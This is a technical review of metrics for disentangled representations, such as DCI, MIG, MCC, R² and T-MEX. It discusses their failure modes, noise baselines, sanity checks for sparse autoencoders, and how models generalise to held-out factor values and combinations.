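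The modularity score is the one standard score that is safe to leave out. In the large comparison by Locatello and colleagues, the other scores mostly ranked models on dSprites in a similar order, but modularity did not. Carbonneau and colleagues also found it too optimistic in most of their experiments.

InfoM and DCI-D agree better, but not fully. Across the models that Hsu and colleagues trained, the rank correlation was 0.80 between InfoM and DCI-D, and 0.59 between the two compactness scores. On Falcor3D, a dataset of one rendered scene under changing light and camera positions, β-VAE and an autoencoder with discrete latents both scored 0.71 on InfoM, but 0.32 and 0.50 respectively on DCI-D.

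In the same experiments, an ordinary autoencoder on Shapes3D scored 0.98 for explicitness (InfoE) but 0.41 for modularity (InfoM). A linear predictor could recover nearly everything about the factors, although the individual latents mixed them.

A code with more active latents than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, because the extra latents must either repeat a factor or mix several. In that case, Hsu and colleagues prioritise modularity over compactness, as does *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*.

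### Correlation and regression

MCC uses the absolute correlation between every factor and every latent. An algorithm pairs each factor with a different latent to maximise the total correlation, and the score is the average over the pairs. The algorithm has to consider all the factors together, because choosing the best latent for one factor can lower the total. Suppose x has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with two latents, and y has correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 with the same two. Pairing x with the first latent and y with the second gives an average of 0.5. Pairing x with the second and y with the first gives 0.75, which is the MCC.

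The correlation may be Pearson's, which measures how close a relation is to a straight line, or Spearman's, which uses only the order of the values. The two can give very different scores. For example, the code (y³, eˣ) is perfectly disentangled and has a Spearman MCC of 1. But when x and y run from 1 to 32, the Pearson correlations are 0.92 for y and 0.44 for x, so the Pearson MCC is 0.68. An MCC is therefore ambiguous if the paper doesn't name the correlation it used.

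For R², one fits a linear regression from all the latents to each factor, using part of the labelled images. On the remaining images,

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²,

where ẑ is the prediction and z̄ is the factor's mean. The final score is the average over factors. Any invertible linear mixing of the latents leaves it unchanged, because the regression can undo the mixing. A distortion does change it. For (y³, eˣ), R² is about 0.52.

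Joshi and colleagues match these scores to the levels of recovery that theorems guarantee. Pearson MCC suits recovery up to the order and scale of the factors, Spearman MCC also allows a separate distortion of each factor, and R² suits recovery up to any linear mixing. Of the 62 papers they reviewed on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. Studies of image generators more often report DCI, the FactorVAE score and MIG, so results from the two fields are hard to compare even when the datasets are the same.

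### What the scores cost

The table shows typical settings. The MCC and R² settings come from Joshi and colleagues' simulations, the InfoMEC settings from Hsu and colleagues, and the rest from Locatello and colleagues.

| Score | Property | Labelled images | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Modularity | 15,000 groups of 128 | About 1.9 million encodings and one linear classifier |
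| FactorVAE | Modularity | 15,000 groups of 64, plus 10,000 for the variances | About a million encodings, then counting |
| MIG | Compactness | 10,000 | One information estimate per factor and latent; fast |
| SAP | Compactness | 15,000 | One small predictor per factor and latent |
| DCI | One score for each property | 15,000 | One set of trees per factor, plus tuning; slowest |
| Modularity score | Modularity | 10,000 | Same as MIG |
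| MCC | A separate latent for each factor | 1,000 | Correlations and a matching; fast |
| R² | Explicitness | 1,000 | One linear regression per factor; fast |
| InfoMEC | One score for each property | 10,000 | A neighbour search per factor and latent, and one linear model per factor |

Groups can reuse images, so the first two scores do not need a million different images. For most of the other scores, smaller samples are often enough. Carbonneau and colleagues scored random mixtures of factors with increasing amounts of data, and nearly all the scores were close to their final values by 1,000 samples. Using only 100 is riskier. When Locatello and colleagues scored the same models twice with 100 examples each time, the two rankings agreed much less than they did with 10,000. The FactorVAE score was among the most stable in that test, followed by DCI-D and MIG.

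### Two codes on which the scores disagree

The table compares two codes for two independent factors, x and y, with equal variance. One code rotates the factors by 45 degrees, giving the latents (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2. The other stores x twice and y once. The scores assume exact mutual information and a DCI predictor that gives equally useful latents equal importance.

| Score | Rotated code | Duplicated code (x, x, y) |
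|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.50 (chance) | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 0.50 (chance) | 1 |
| MIG | 0 | 0.50 |
| SAP | 0 | 0.50 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0 | 1 |
| DCI completeness | 0 | 0.68 |
| Modularity score | 0 | 1 |
| MCC (Pearson) | 0.71 | 1 |
| R² | 1 | 1 |
| InfoM | 0 | 1 |
| InfoC | 0 | 0.63 |
| InfoE | 1 | 1 |

In the rotated code, adding the latents and dividing by √2 gives x exactly, so R² is 1. Each latent has a correlation of magnitude 1/√2 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71. DCI-D is 0 because both latents are equally important for both factors. An MCC of 0.71 is the lowest that any rotation of two such factors can produce, so it doesn't indicate partial success. It is still higher than the 0.68 of the perfectly disentangled code (y³, eˣ), so Pearson MCC ranks the two codes in the wrong order.

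Whether the rotated code deserves a DCI-D of 0 depends on the definition of disentanglement, and Higgins and colleagues' definition accepts such codes. Carbonneau and colleagues consider the low scores a shortcoming and argue that a metric should identify the right axes before scoring a code. Someone who accepts directions other than the code's own axes can fit a linear map from the code to the factors on one set of images, apply it to another set, and score the result. This shows whether separate directions exist, but not whether the model learned them without the fitted map.

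In the duplicated code, x has a MIG of 0 because two latents carry the same information about it, and y has a MIG of 1. DCI-D is 1 because every latent follows a single factor. Carbonneau and colleagues tested larger codes of this kind. When a code stored each of four factors twice, MIG was 0 and DCI completeness with random forests was 0.7. When a code stored each of two factors four times, completeness fell to 0.4, while MIG stayed at its minimum of 0. MIG was also 0 when a code stored each angle as its sine and cosine, which is a sensible way to encode an angle.

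Duplicates inflate a score that adds up credit over latents. In the duplicated code, the two copies of x would each earn full credit, so the total for two factors would be 3 instead of 2. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) assigns each latent's credit to the factor it follows most closely and caps the total for each factor at 1. For this code, the capped sum divided by the number of factors is 1. A factor that no latent follows adds nothing, so leaving out y would reduce the score to 0.5.

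The scores disagree in the same ways on trained models. Locatello and colleagues compared two models on Shapes3D that looked about equally disentangled when one latent was varied at a time. The FactorVAE model had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI-D of 0.77, while the DIP-VAE-I model had 0.33 and 0.94. Rasal and colleagues' runs of EncDiff on the same dataset averaged 0.828 for DCI-D and 0.921 for the FactorVAE score, but only 0.218 for MIG. This pattern would arise if single factors were spread over several latents, although poorly placed bins could also lower the MIG.

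The choice of score can therefore determine which model looks best. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAE with 36 combinations of β and code size on each of two datasets, and ranked the models by each score. Many of the rankings were only weakly related, and some were partly reversed. The choice of score can also change which factors look most entangled within a single model. In one Shapes3D model, these appeared to be object colour and size when measured by tree importances, but viewing angle and wall colour when measured by mutual information.

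### Which scores to report

The choice of score should depend on the claim. For the claim that each latent follows one factor, the appropriate score is DCI-D, computed with well-tuned trees. Locatello and colleagues recommend applying the DCI formula to both tree importances and mutual information, ideally side by side, to show whether the result depends on the estimation method. InfoM is a reasonable alternative when DCI is too slow.

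Supporting the stronger claim that every factor has a single latent also requires DCI completeness or InfoC. MIG is useful for comparison with older papers, but a low value does not show whether a factor is spread over two latents or ten. A low compactness score should not count against the model for factors such as hue or angle, which a good code may represent as a circle.

A claim about recovery should be tested with the version of MCC or R² that matches the theorem behind it. If the theorem allows linear mixing, for example, a low DCI-D does not contradict it. According to Joshi and colleagues, MCC, R² and DCI-D are all reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many latents as factors. Correlated factors or extra latents can distort the scores.

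Single-latent scores don't test whether different groups of latents hold different factors. A better test is to predict every factor from each group separately. If the factors are independent, each factor's R² should be high using its own group and close to 0 using any other group. A nonlinear predictor is safer for checking the other groups, since a linear one could miss information encoded nonlinearly.

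None of these scores is sufficient to support a claim that users can edit images with the latents. The scores use only the encoder, so a decoder could ignore a perfectly disentangled latent without changing any of them. Supporting that claim requires testing the generated images, for example with Barami and colleagues' swap tests.

A model can have a high average score even if it fails to separate one of the factors. With five factors, an average completeness of 0.8 could mean that each factor scores 0.8, or that four score 1 and one scores 0. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting a separate result for each factor, and running the scoring procedure several times to report a standard deviation. For DCI and the information scores, publishing the full table of latents and factors as well takes no extra work. Readers also need to know the type of predictor or bins, the number of latents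 and the number of labelled images, since changing any of these can change the score of the same code.

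## Checking whether a score can be trusted

Comparing two scores on trained models can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong, because nobody knows in advance how well each model separates the factors. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues found only mild agreement between the scores on four of their seven datasets, although most scores ranked the models similarly on dSprites. The pairs of scores that agreed most were BetaVAE with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI-D.

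The agreement between MIG and DCI-D is surprising, since MIG measures compactness and DCI-D measures modularity. In the longer version of the study, Locatello and colleagues applied the formulas behind several scores to the same table of latents and factors. MIG then agreed closely with SAP and DCI completeness, and less with DCI-D. Each score normally estimates its own table in its own way, which had hidden part of the difference between compactness and modularity.

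Even two scores for the same property can rank models in opposite orders. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that splits a signal into frequency components before encoding it. On recordings of real speech, the model's codes scored higher than those of ordinary VAEs on DCI-D but lower on modularity.

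### Codes with a known right answer

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing factor values at random and calculating the code from them with a formula, instead of training an encoder. They therefore know exactly how the code and the factors are related. For example, if each latent is a rescaled copy of one factor, a score that tests for one latent per factor should be 1, and any other value is an error in the score. Most of their experiments use five factors and 1,000 samples, and they focus on MCC, DCI-D and R².

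A score can be wrong in two ways. It is a false positive if it is high for a code that has not recovered the factors to the level claimed, and a false negative if it is low for a code that has.

Correlated factors cause false positives in MCC. Suppose two latents each mix in some of the other factor, so that c₁ = x + εy and c₂ = εx + y, where x and y have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and ε is between 0 and 1. The correlation of each latent with its main factor is

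(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With a mixing weight of ε = 0.5, the MCC is 0.89 when the factors x and y are independent and 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9. The latents are equally mixed in both cases, but when y closely resembles x, adding half of y to x barely lowers the correlation with x. As ρ approaches 1 or −1, the MCC approaches 1. In the experiments, mixed codes reached an MCC of up to 0.97.

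DCI-D fell almost to 0 even for moderately mixed codes. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative, which is fair only if the claim being tested is recovery up to linear mixing. DCI-D's real drawback is that it hardly distinguishes moderate from severe mixing. R² remained reliable because linear mixing does not affect it.

R² loses this advantage when the regression uses only part of the code. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, consider two factors related by z₂ = az₁ + e, where e is independent noise, and a latent that encodes only z₁. The R² for predicting z₂ from this latent is

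a²Var(z₁) / (a²Var(z₁) + Var(e)).

If a and Var(z₁) are 1 and Var(e) is 0.25, the result is 0.8, although the latent contains no information about z₂ beyond what can be inferred from z₁. Predicting every factor from every group of latents is therefore a fair test of separation only when the factors in the test set are independent.

### Missing factors and factors tied by a law

MCC can also be perfect for a code that omits most of the factors. Joshi and colleagues started with a code that copied ten factors exactly, then removed the factors from it one by one. The MCC stayed at 1 even when only one factor was left, because it averages over matched pairs and the one remaining pair matched perfectly. Dividing by all ten factors instead would give 0.1, about what R² gives if the factors are independent.

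They prove that DCI-D tends to 1 for such a code, because a dropped factor has no importance for any latent and so disappears from the weighted average. In their experiment, however, DCI-D declined steadily as factors were dropped. The software could explain the difference. Some tree libraries rescale the importances for each factor to sum to 1 even when the prediction fails, so a dropped factor would add meaningless importance to several latents and lower the score. A separate R² for each factor shows which factors the code is missing.

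Leaving out a factor does not always lose information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a current flowing through a resistor, with sensors that record the temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Two laws connect these quantities:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the material responds to temperature. Only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A code containing just T and I is complete, since T determines R, and then I and R determine V. A code containing R and V would be complete too.

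A list of factors is therefore one description among several, and we can't tell from the code which one is appropriate. An engineer who wants to prevent overheating might choose temperature and current, while one designing a power supply might choose voltage and current. The same applies to the level of detail. Saulus and colleagues note that one can describe brain activity neuron by neuron or by groups of neurons that respond to the same stimuli.

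The scores handle such laws inconsistently. When one of ten factors was the cube of another, R² and DCI-D correctly stayed close to 1 for a code that left out the cube. But when one factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage does, every score wrongly rated the nine-latent code as incomplete. If two independent factors are symmetric around 0, their product is uncorrelated with either of them, so a linear regression cannot predict it. A flexible enough predictor could learn the product, but the nonlinear one in this experiment did not.

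A law relating two factors, T and R, can also lower the score of a perfect code. If one latent copies T and another copies R, a decision tree can use either latent to predict either factor. Each latent then appears to encode both factors, and DCI-D falls below 1.

### More latents than factors

Extra latents can make a mixed code look better separated. Joshi and colleagues built codes in which each latent was a different linear mixture of five factors. DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many.

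Chance alignment probably explains much of this increase. If the latents are random mixtures of five independent factors, the best of five latents typically correlates at about 0.7 with a given factor, and the best of fifty at about 0.9. A predictor can use only these few latents, which makes the table of importances look much cleaner.

MCC can be misleadingly low when a factor is spread over several latents. It was about 0.85 for a code that stored each factor as a sine and a cosine, and about 0.65 for one that divided each factor's range among ten latents. DCI-D stayed near 1 for both because each latent still depended on only one factor. R² was high for linear mixtures but fell sharply for a code that contained both nonlinear copies of single factors and nonlinear mixtures of several. The only extra latents that left all three scores unchanged were rescaled copies of single factors.

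The problem was much smaller with a moderate surplus of latents. With 20 factors and 40 latents, the mixed code still scored clearly lower than the separated ones on both MCC and DCI-D.

### Why noise can score well

A code made of random numbers should score about 0, but in Joshi and colleagues' test, such a code had a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples.

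This happens because MCC chooses the best match from many candidates. Even if a latent has nothing to do with a factor, their correlation in a finite sample is rarely exactly 0. With n samples, it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such chance correlations grows roughly like

√(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. For 64 latents and 500 samples, this gives √(2 × 4.16 / 500), or about 0.13. Joshi and colleagues treat the formula as a rough lower bound, and the noise in their comparison scored higher than the formula at every setting. The number of factors hardly matters, since each one has about the same chance of a lucky match.

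One recommendation is not to rely on MCC when there is more than one latent for every ten samples. But the ratio alone is a poor guide, because the formula depends on the number of latents only through a logarithm.

| Latents | Samples | Latents per sample | √(2 log m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
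| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |

The chance level is almost the same with 4,096 latents and 400 samples as with 10 latents and 100 samples, even though the first case has a hundred times as many latents per sample.

We can therefore infer little about larger samples from the MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues list a bound of 0.48 beside it, which corresponds to 10 latents and 20 samples. Chance doesn't seem to explain the 0.83 with 20 samples, because the largest of ten chance correlations would average only about 0.42. But if the program calculated the MCC on a held-out fifth of the data, which would be four samples, noise would score about 0.8.

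Because such details matter, measuring the chance level is safer than relying on the formula. One can shuffle the labels so that each code is paired with another image's factor values, then compute the score with the same program. This leaves the codes and factor values unchanged but removes any relation between them. Repeating the process 100 times gives an average and a range for the chance score. If the average is 0.13, a model's MCC of 0.2 is weak evidence, but chance cannot explain an MCC of 0.9.

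R² on held-out samples stayed near 0 for noise, because a regression fitted to chance patterns fails on new data. DCI-D and the scores based on mutual information rose moderately when samples were scarce.

All these results come from artificial codes, so they show that the scores can fail in these ways, but not how often they do on trained encoders. The study also leaves out discrete factors, such as shape in dSprites, and encoders whose output is random, such as a VAE that uses sampled latents instead of means.

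### Corrected scores

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) identifies two other weaknesses. One is that many scores choose the best latent for each factor separately, so they can choose the same latent twice. In one example, images show blue or yellow squares and circles. Latent 1 is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for blue circles and yellow squares, so it predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. Latent 2 is noise, so these scores choose latent 1 for both factors.

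Suppose latent 2 instead predicts shape with 70% accuracy. The code is now closer to one latent per factor, but its MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13 because latent 2 narrows the gap between the best two latents for shape. DCI and SAP also fall.

To correct this, Mahon and colleagues match all the factors at once, each to a different latent. Their single-neuron classification score (SNC) measures how well each factor can be predicted from its matched latent, on a scale where guessing scores 0. In the example, SNC rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

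The other weakness is that a score that examines latents one at a time cannot detect information that several latents hold jointly. Suppose a factor is 1 when two binary latents differ and 0 when they are equal. If the latents are independent and each is equally often 0 and 1, neither reveals anything about the factor by itself, but together they determine it. Neuron knockout (NK) compares two neural networks, one that predicts the factor from all the latents and one that predicts it without the factor's own latent. A large drop in accuracy is a good sign, because it means that the other latents cannot replace the missing one.

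For β-TCVAE on Shapes3D, a network given all the latents predicted the factors with 99.9% average accuracy, but SNC was only 20.1%. Removing a factor's own latent reduced accuracy by just 8.1 percentage points, so nearly all the information about the factor was also available in the other latents. SNC also correlated more strongly than the older scores with how well classifiers recognised new combinations of shape and size.

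Both scores are suitable for testing the claim that each factor has exactly one latent, but they are too strict for weaker claims. If a code stores x twice, removing one copy loses no information, so the NK for x is 0. Correlated factors can also lower NK, because latents for other factors then help to predict the factor whose latent was removed.

Yao and colleagues designed test-based measurement exclusivity (T-MEX), a score for correlated factors. The user makes a table of which factors each latent should encode. For every latent and factor, a statistical test checks whether the two are still related once all the other factors are known. T-MEX is the number of test results that contradict the table, so lower is better. A latent that encodes only factor z₁ can pass even if it predicts the correlated factor z₂ well, because z₂ adds no information about the latent once z₁ is known.

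They tested three versions of a latent that was supposed to encode only z₁, in a simulation with three related factors.

| Version of the latent | T-MEX | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed with z₂ and z₃ | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

R² makes the mixed latent seem to contain less of z₂ and z₃ than the well-trained latent, but T-MEX correctly detects both unwanted factors in the mixed one. The T-MEX value of 0.12 for the well-trained latent is close to the average of 0.1 false alarms expected from two tests with a 5% error rate.

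T-MEX scores depend on the choice of statistical test, and a trace of an unwanted factor counts as much as a heavy mixture if the test detects it. Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX needed at least about 500 samples, and they list it as failing their criteria for dropped factors and extra latents. None of the 62 papers in their review used it, so there are few published values for comparison.

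### When nobody knows the true factors

Large pretrained models combine several of these problems. Nobody has a complete list of their factors, one layer can have thousands of latents, and researchers may have labels for only a few hundred examples. They can still test for particular concepts, such as the tense of a sentence, but the results apply only to those concepts. A latent that matches none of them may still be meaningful. In the resistor example, if researchers tested only for current and temperature, a latent for voltage might look like an unwanted mixture of the two.

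When labels are scarce, splitting them prevents chance matches from inflating a correlation. With 500 labelled examples, one could use 250 to choose the best latent for a concept and the other 250 to measure its correlation with that concept. If the latents were only noise, the second correlation would typically be about 0.05 in absolute value, however many latents there were to choose from.

Many researchers analyse these models with sparse autoencoders, which re-encode a layer's activations as a large set of latents, only a few of which are active for any input. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial activations with known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active in each sample. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models,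 four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the rarer ones.

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues used autoencoders with partly random components as baselines. One baseline kept the direction of every latent at its random starting value and trained only the rest. Another let each direction change, but required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. On activations from language models such as Gemma-2-2B, the baselines scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders:

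| Test | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that a high score on these tests is not enough to establish that training found meaningful features. It does not follow that the trained features are random, since the baseline that matched full training on interpretability could still adjust its directions, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning.

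Researchers can also randomise the language model. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can have interpretability scores similar to those for a trained model. One possible reason is that a random network preserves some of the sparse structure in its input. Randomising the language model tests whether a score depends on what that model learned, whereas Korznikov and colleagues' baselines test whether it depends on what the autoencoder learned. A score should pass both tests before researchers use it as evidence that an autoencoder has found features the language model learned.

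### A checklist for a trustworthy score

1. State the level of recovery before computing anything, and choose scores that match it. Check whether the factors are correlated or tied by a law, since either can invalidate the usual choice.

2. Check that there are enough samples. Compute the score again on several random halves of the test set. If the results differ by as much as the models being compared, the comparison needs more labels.

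3. Report a noise baseline beside every score. Use shuffled labels with the same number of latents, the same number of samples and the same program. For features of a pretrained model, add baselines with a random autoencoder and a random model.

4. Compare models with the same number of latents. If this is impossible, build a random linear mixture of the true factors for each number of latents and score it too. If a mixture with 50 latents has a DCI-D of 0.80, a trained model with 50 latents and the same score has shown no sign of separating the factors.

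5. Use several scores that fail in different ways. R² for each factor reveals missing factors, DCI-D tests whether latents mix factors, and neuron knockout can find information that several latents hold jointly. If the scores disagree, inspect the full table of latents and factors before deciding which one to believe.

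## Testing on values and combinations left out of training

Even a trustworthy score describes only the images used to compute it. If those images cover the same factor values and combinations as the training set, a DCI-D close to 1 shows that the encoder separates the factors on those values and combinations, but not how it handles unseen ones. To test that, researchers leave some values or combinations out of training and evaluate the model on them.

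### Building the splits

Schott and colleagues split each of their datasets in four ways, each time using about 30% of the images for training and the rest for testing. Applied to the 1,024 spot images, their splits would work like this:

- Random: a random 30% of the positions go into training.
- Composition: a spot goes into training if it lies in the first five columns or the first five rows. The 295 training positions form an L along two edges of the image. Every column and every row appears in training, but no spot has both coordinates above 5.
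- Interpolation: certain columns and rows, spaced at regular intervals, never appear in training. A spot goes into the test set if either of its coordinates has a withheld value.
- Extrapolation: the same rule applies, but the withheld values are all those above a threshold.

When a dataset has several factors, withholding a few values of each removes most of the data. For the extrapolation split of dSprites, Schott and colleagues withheld 2 of the 6 scales, 8 of the 40 orientations, and 7 of the 32 values of each position coordinate. An image stays in training only if none of these four factors has a withheld value, so the training share is (4/6) × (32/40) × (25/32)² = 0.33. They did not split along shape, because shapes have no natural order.

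A high score on a random split is weak evidence of performance on the other three splits because nearly every test image has a close neighbour in training. Away from the edges, about 94% of the held-out spots have a training spot in one of the eight positions around them. A model that memorised its training spots and gave each new image the position of the nearest one would have an R² of about 0.99. The same model would score about 0.23 on the composition split, where copying a neighbour fails because test spots can be far from any training position. For example, a spot at column 20, row 25 is 15 columns from the nearest one.

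The interpolation split of dSprites is also fairly easy, because most of its gaps in position are only one step wide. Liang and colleagues set a harder test for diffusion models by leaving out whole strips of positions.

### Seventeen approaches on held-out images

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches. Ten used networks trained from scratch to predict the factors from labelled images, and three used large networks pretrained on photographs. The other four were disentanglement methods: β-VAE and three that learn from pairs of related images. For these four, the researchers froze the encoder after training and trained a small readout network to predict the factors from the code, using only labels from the training split.

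The table shows the average R² of four approaches. A negative R² means the squared error is larger than the factor's variance over the whole dataset. SlowVAE learns from pairs of images in which few factors change much. The CNN and DenseNet are supervised convolutional networks. The dSprites figures use a version with only orientations below 90 degrees, so each square's orientation is unambiguous.

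| Dataset | Approach | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | β-VAE | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| dSprites | SlowVAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| dSprites | CNN | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| dSprites | DenseNet | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Shapes3D | SlowVAE | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
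| Shapes3D | CNN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Shapes3D | DenseNet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| MPI3D, photographs | β-VAE | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| MPI3D, photographs | SlowVAE | 0.89 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| MPI3D, photographs | CNN | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MPI3D, photographs | DenseNet | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

Almost none of these differences appear on the random split. On MPI3D, the CNN and DenseNet both score 1.00 on random test images, but neither exceeds 0.55 on any other split. Shapes3D is the exception, since most approaches passed its composition test. Schott and colleagues attribute this to the fixed layout of its images.

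The drop was largest on the photographs of MPI3D. Most results were similar when Schott and colleagues repeated the tests on the simple rendered version of the same scenes, so the use of photographs does not seem to be the cause. They suspect the scenes themselves are harder, because the arm rotates in three dimensions and hides parts of the object.

Some of the drop on MPI3D also comes from how the dataset numbers its colours. The object colours are numbered in the order white, green, red, blue, brown and olive. The interpolation split withholds blue, and the model must then predict its number, but nothing about blue places it between red and brown. The extrapolation split has the same problem with olive. The composition split avoids it by withholding only combinations of the two joint angles, so the low composition scores are stronger evidence of failure.

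Architecture made a large difference in some cases. On the limited dSprites, CoordConv, a convolutional network that also receives the coordinates of each pixel, scored 0.99 on composition, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary CNN. Pretraining raised ResNet-50's extrapolation score on the photographs from 0.22 to 0.54. Adding noise, blur and small distortions to the training images did not improve extrapolation on average.

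### What happens to an unseen value

An average over all factors does not show which factors were predicted poorly. Schott and colleagues therefore also tested images in which only one factor had an unseen value. For example, they checked whether the model still predicted a heart's position correctly when the heart was larger than any in training. Predictions of the familiar factors usually stayed close to their accuracy on the random split, although they varied more. Most of the error came from the unseen factor.

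When a value lay beyond the training range, the models tended to predict something closer to the training mean. Schott and colleagues measured this with the ratio

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|,

which was below 1 in most cases. This ratio alone cannot distinguish a prediction that stops at the edge of the training range from one that falls back towards the middle. Suppose training covers positions 0 to 24, with a mean of 12, and the true position is 28. A prediction of 24 gives a ratio of 0.75, and a prediction of 16 gives 0.25.

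The R² scores suggest that the models did worse than a model that predicts every familiar value correctly and replaces each unseen value with the nearest familiar one. In Shapes3D, such a model would score about 0.92 on the extrapolation split, because most factors in most test images are familiar. None of the 17 approaches scored above 0.68.

Hue may explain part of this shortfall. The extrapolation split withholds the last two of ten hues, which lie between the eighth hue and the first on the colour circle. A network that treats an unseen hue as a blend of its two neighbours would average a high number and a low one, giving a value near the middle of the range. For factors such as hue, "extrapolation" is therefore interpolation across the point where the numbering restarts. Position and size do not have this problem, so they are better choices for an extrapolation test.

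### What a perfect code shows

Across the four disentanglement methods, models with a higher DCI-D tended to predict held-out factors better (the Pearson correlation was 0.63, but varied by dataset and split). The disentanglement methods still generally did worse on held-out images than the supervised networks.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schott and colleagues computed DCI-D on codes for the training and test images together. If an encoder places the held-out images in the wrong part of the code, both its DCI-D and its readout accuracy will fall. The correlation could therefore arise even if separating the factors on the training images did not improve readout accuracy on the held-out ones.

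They also gave the readout network a perfect code, either the true factor values or those values with their signs reversed. They still trained it only on the training split, but its R² was at least 0.99 on every dataset and split, including extrapolation. A small network can therefore recover the factors of a new image if the image's code is correct, so the readout was not what limited the other models.

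This result does not show that a disentangled encoder will generalise, because the experiment supplied the correct code for the held-out images too. A trained encoder has to compute that code from images outside its training set, which is the hard part. The readout's task was also unusually simple, since it only had to copy its input or reverse its sign. If a latent were y³ instead of y, as some identifiability theorems allow, the readout would have to extrapolate a curve beyond the training range. Schott and colleagues did not test such codes.

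### Reconstructing what training left out

A generator has to draw a new combination as well as recognise it. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs on dSprites and Shapes3D, leaving out some images in three ways, and then tested how well the models reconstructed the missing images.

| Exclusion | Example in dSprites | Share of images left out | Result |
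|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Ellipses in the bottom right corner, within one range of sizes and one range of angles | About 0.4% | Success |
| Recombination to range | All squares in the right half | About 17% | Failure |
| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half | About 50% | Failure |

In the first row, the training set includes ellipses in that corner at other angles, so the model can succeed by blending very similar training images. In the second, the training set includes squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but no squares on the right. A model that has learned to combine shape with position should still be able to draw the missing images.

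Montero and colleagues compared an ordinary VAE with β-VAE and FactorVAE at several strengths, which produced codes ranging from mixed to well separated. All of them passed the easiest test and failed the other two on both datasets, and models with better separated codes did no better. When they failed on a square on the right, models with mixed codes tended to draw a blurred blob in the correct place, while models with separated codes drew a clear image of a different shape they had seen there. A decoder given the true factor values also failed, a problem that *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* examines in detail.

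Training on reconstruction might not be enough to teach a model how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues designed a task that requires recombination. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and has to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. Training on this task produced well-separated codes without any extra penalty, but the results on excluded combinations hardly changed. For recombination to element, the reconstruction loss fell from 37 in training to 14 on the test images. But it rose from 50 to 346 for recombination to range, and from 32 to more than 19,000 for extrapolation.

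### The encoder fails too

A poor reconstruction could mean that the encoder produced the wrong code or that the decoder could not generate the image from the right one. In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues examined the codes to distinguish these causes. They trained models on the two-image task, identified the latent for each factor, and plotted where the encoder placed the excluded combinations.

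For dSprites and Shapes3D, the encoder shifted the codes of excluded images towards codes it had used in training. For example, a square on the right received a code close to that of another shape on the right. The code was well organised for every training image, so a score computed on those images would not have revealed this problem. On MPI3D the shifts were smaller, but the codes for excluded images were more scattered.

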